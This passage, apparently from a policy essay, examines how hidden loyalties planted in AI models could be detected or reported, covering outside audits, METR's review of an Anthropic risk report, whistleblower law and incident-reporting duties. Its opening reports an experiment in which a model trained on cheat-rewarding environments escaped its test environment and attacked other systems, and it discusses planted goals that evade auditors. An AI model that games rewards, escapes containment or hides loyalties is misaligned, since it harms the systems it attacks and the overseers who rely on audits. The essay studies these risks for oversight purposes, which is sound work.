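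In a related experiment described in August, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while none of the ordinary models Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. This suggests that the simulations can distinguish a badly trained model from a normal one. But the researchers knew which model was which, and the badly trained model misbehaved far more openly than one with a hidden loyalty might. No leading developer appears to have published results from blind tests for hidden loyalties in its everyday monitoring.

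### Outside auditors

Outside auditors are most valuable when the planter may control the internal ones, but they still need the company's cooperation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, and that category would presumably include hidden loyalties. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report had excluded threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing was central.

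METR reviewed the section containing this claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers with this level of access can find weak arguments in a report, but they can't check whether the underlying records are complete.

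METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents should go deeper. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend, and says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not yet done so.

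Dillingham and colleagues also propose that Congress create an independent technical team with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The team would report its results to Congress and, where possible, the public. They point out that the US agencies best placed to test advanced models belong to the executive branch, which has little reason to look for models loyal to it. Until such a team exists, they want independent researchers to test commercially available models, since officials often use the same ones.

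The proposal addresses a real conflict of interest, but Dillingham and colleagues identify a weakness in the interim plan. Auditors in an earlier experiment found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data, which independent researchers usually lack. The proposed team would need the same access to do much better. It would also answer to politicians, who have their own interests.

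Dillingham and colleagues think companies may welcome audits because a company pressured by officials to plant a loyalty could reply that an auditor would find it. But detection rates in published experiments are so low that officials would have little reason to believe this.

### Whistleblowers and duties to report

An employee may know about a hidden loyalty that no audit would find. California's Act bars employers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

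The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and regularly pass those reports to their officers and directors. If an employee accuses one of those people of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. This partly solves the problem an engineer at Crypto AG would have faced, although the colleagues who do receive the report may be allies of the accused.

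The Act's coverage is narrow for this purpose. Former colleagues with no special responsibility for the lottery's computers recognised Tipton's voice, and similar witnesses at an AI company might not qualify for protection. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that quietly slanted policy advice might not meet that test, however important the advice was. Other employment laws may protect some people the Act leaves out. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would offer broader protection but does not appear to have become law.

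A company can also give more of its staff a chance to notice a misleading statement. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had shown the redacted passages to its technical employees and would show them to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. More people could then object if the company used a redaction to hide something.

The duties to report incidents also have gaps. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as a critical safety incident only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovered a loyalty before it had hurt anyone might have no duty to report it under that provision. The deadline also starts at discovery, so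 it doesn't push companies to look for loyalties sooner.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might cover a hidden loyalty that made a model discriminate against people. It is less clear whether the definition would cover one that merely favoured a company or a politician.
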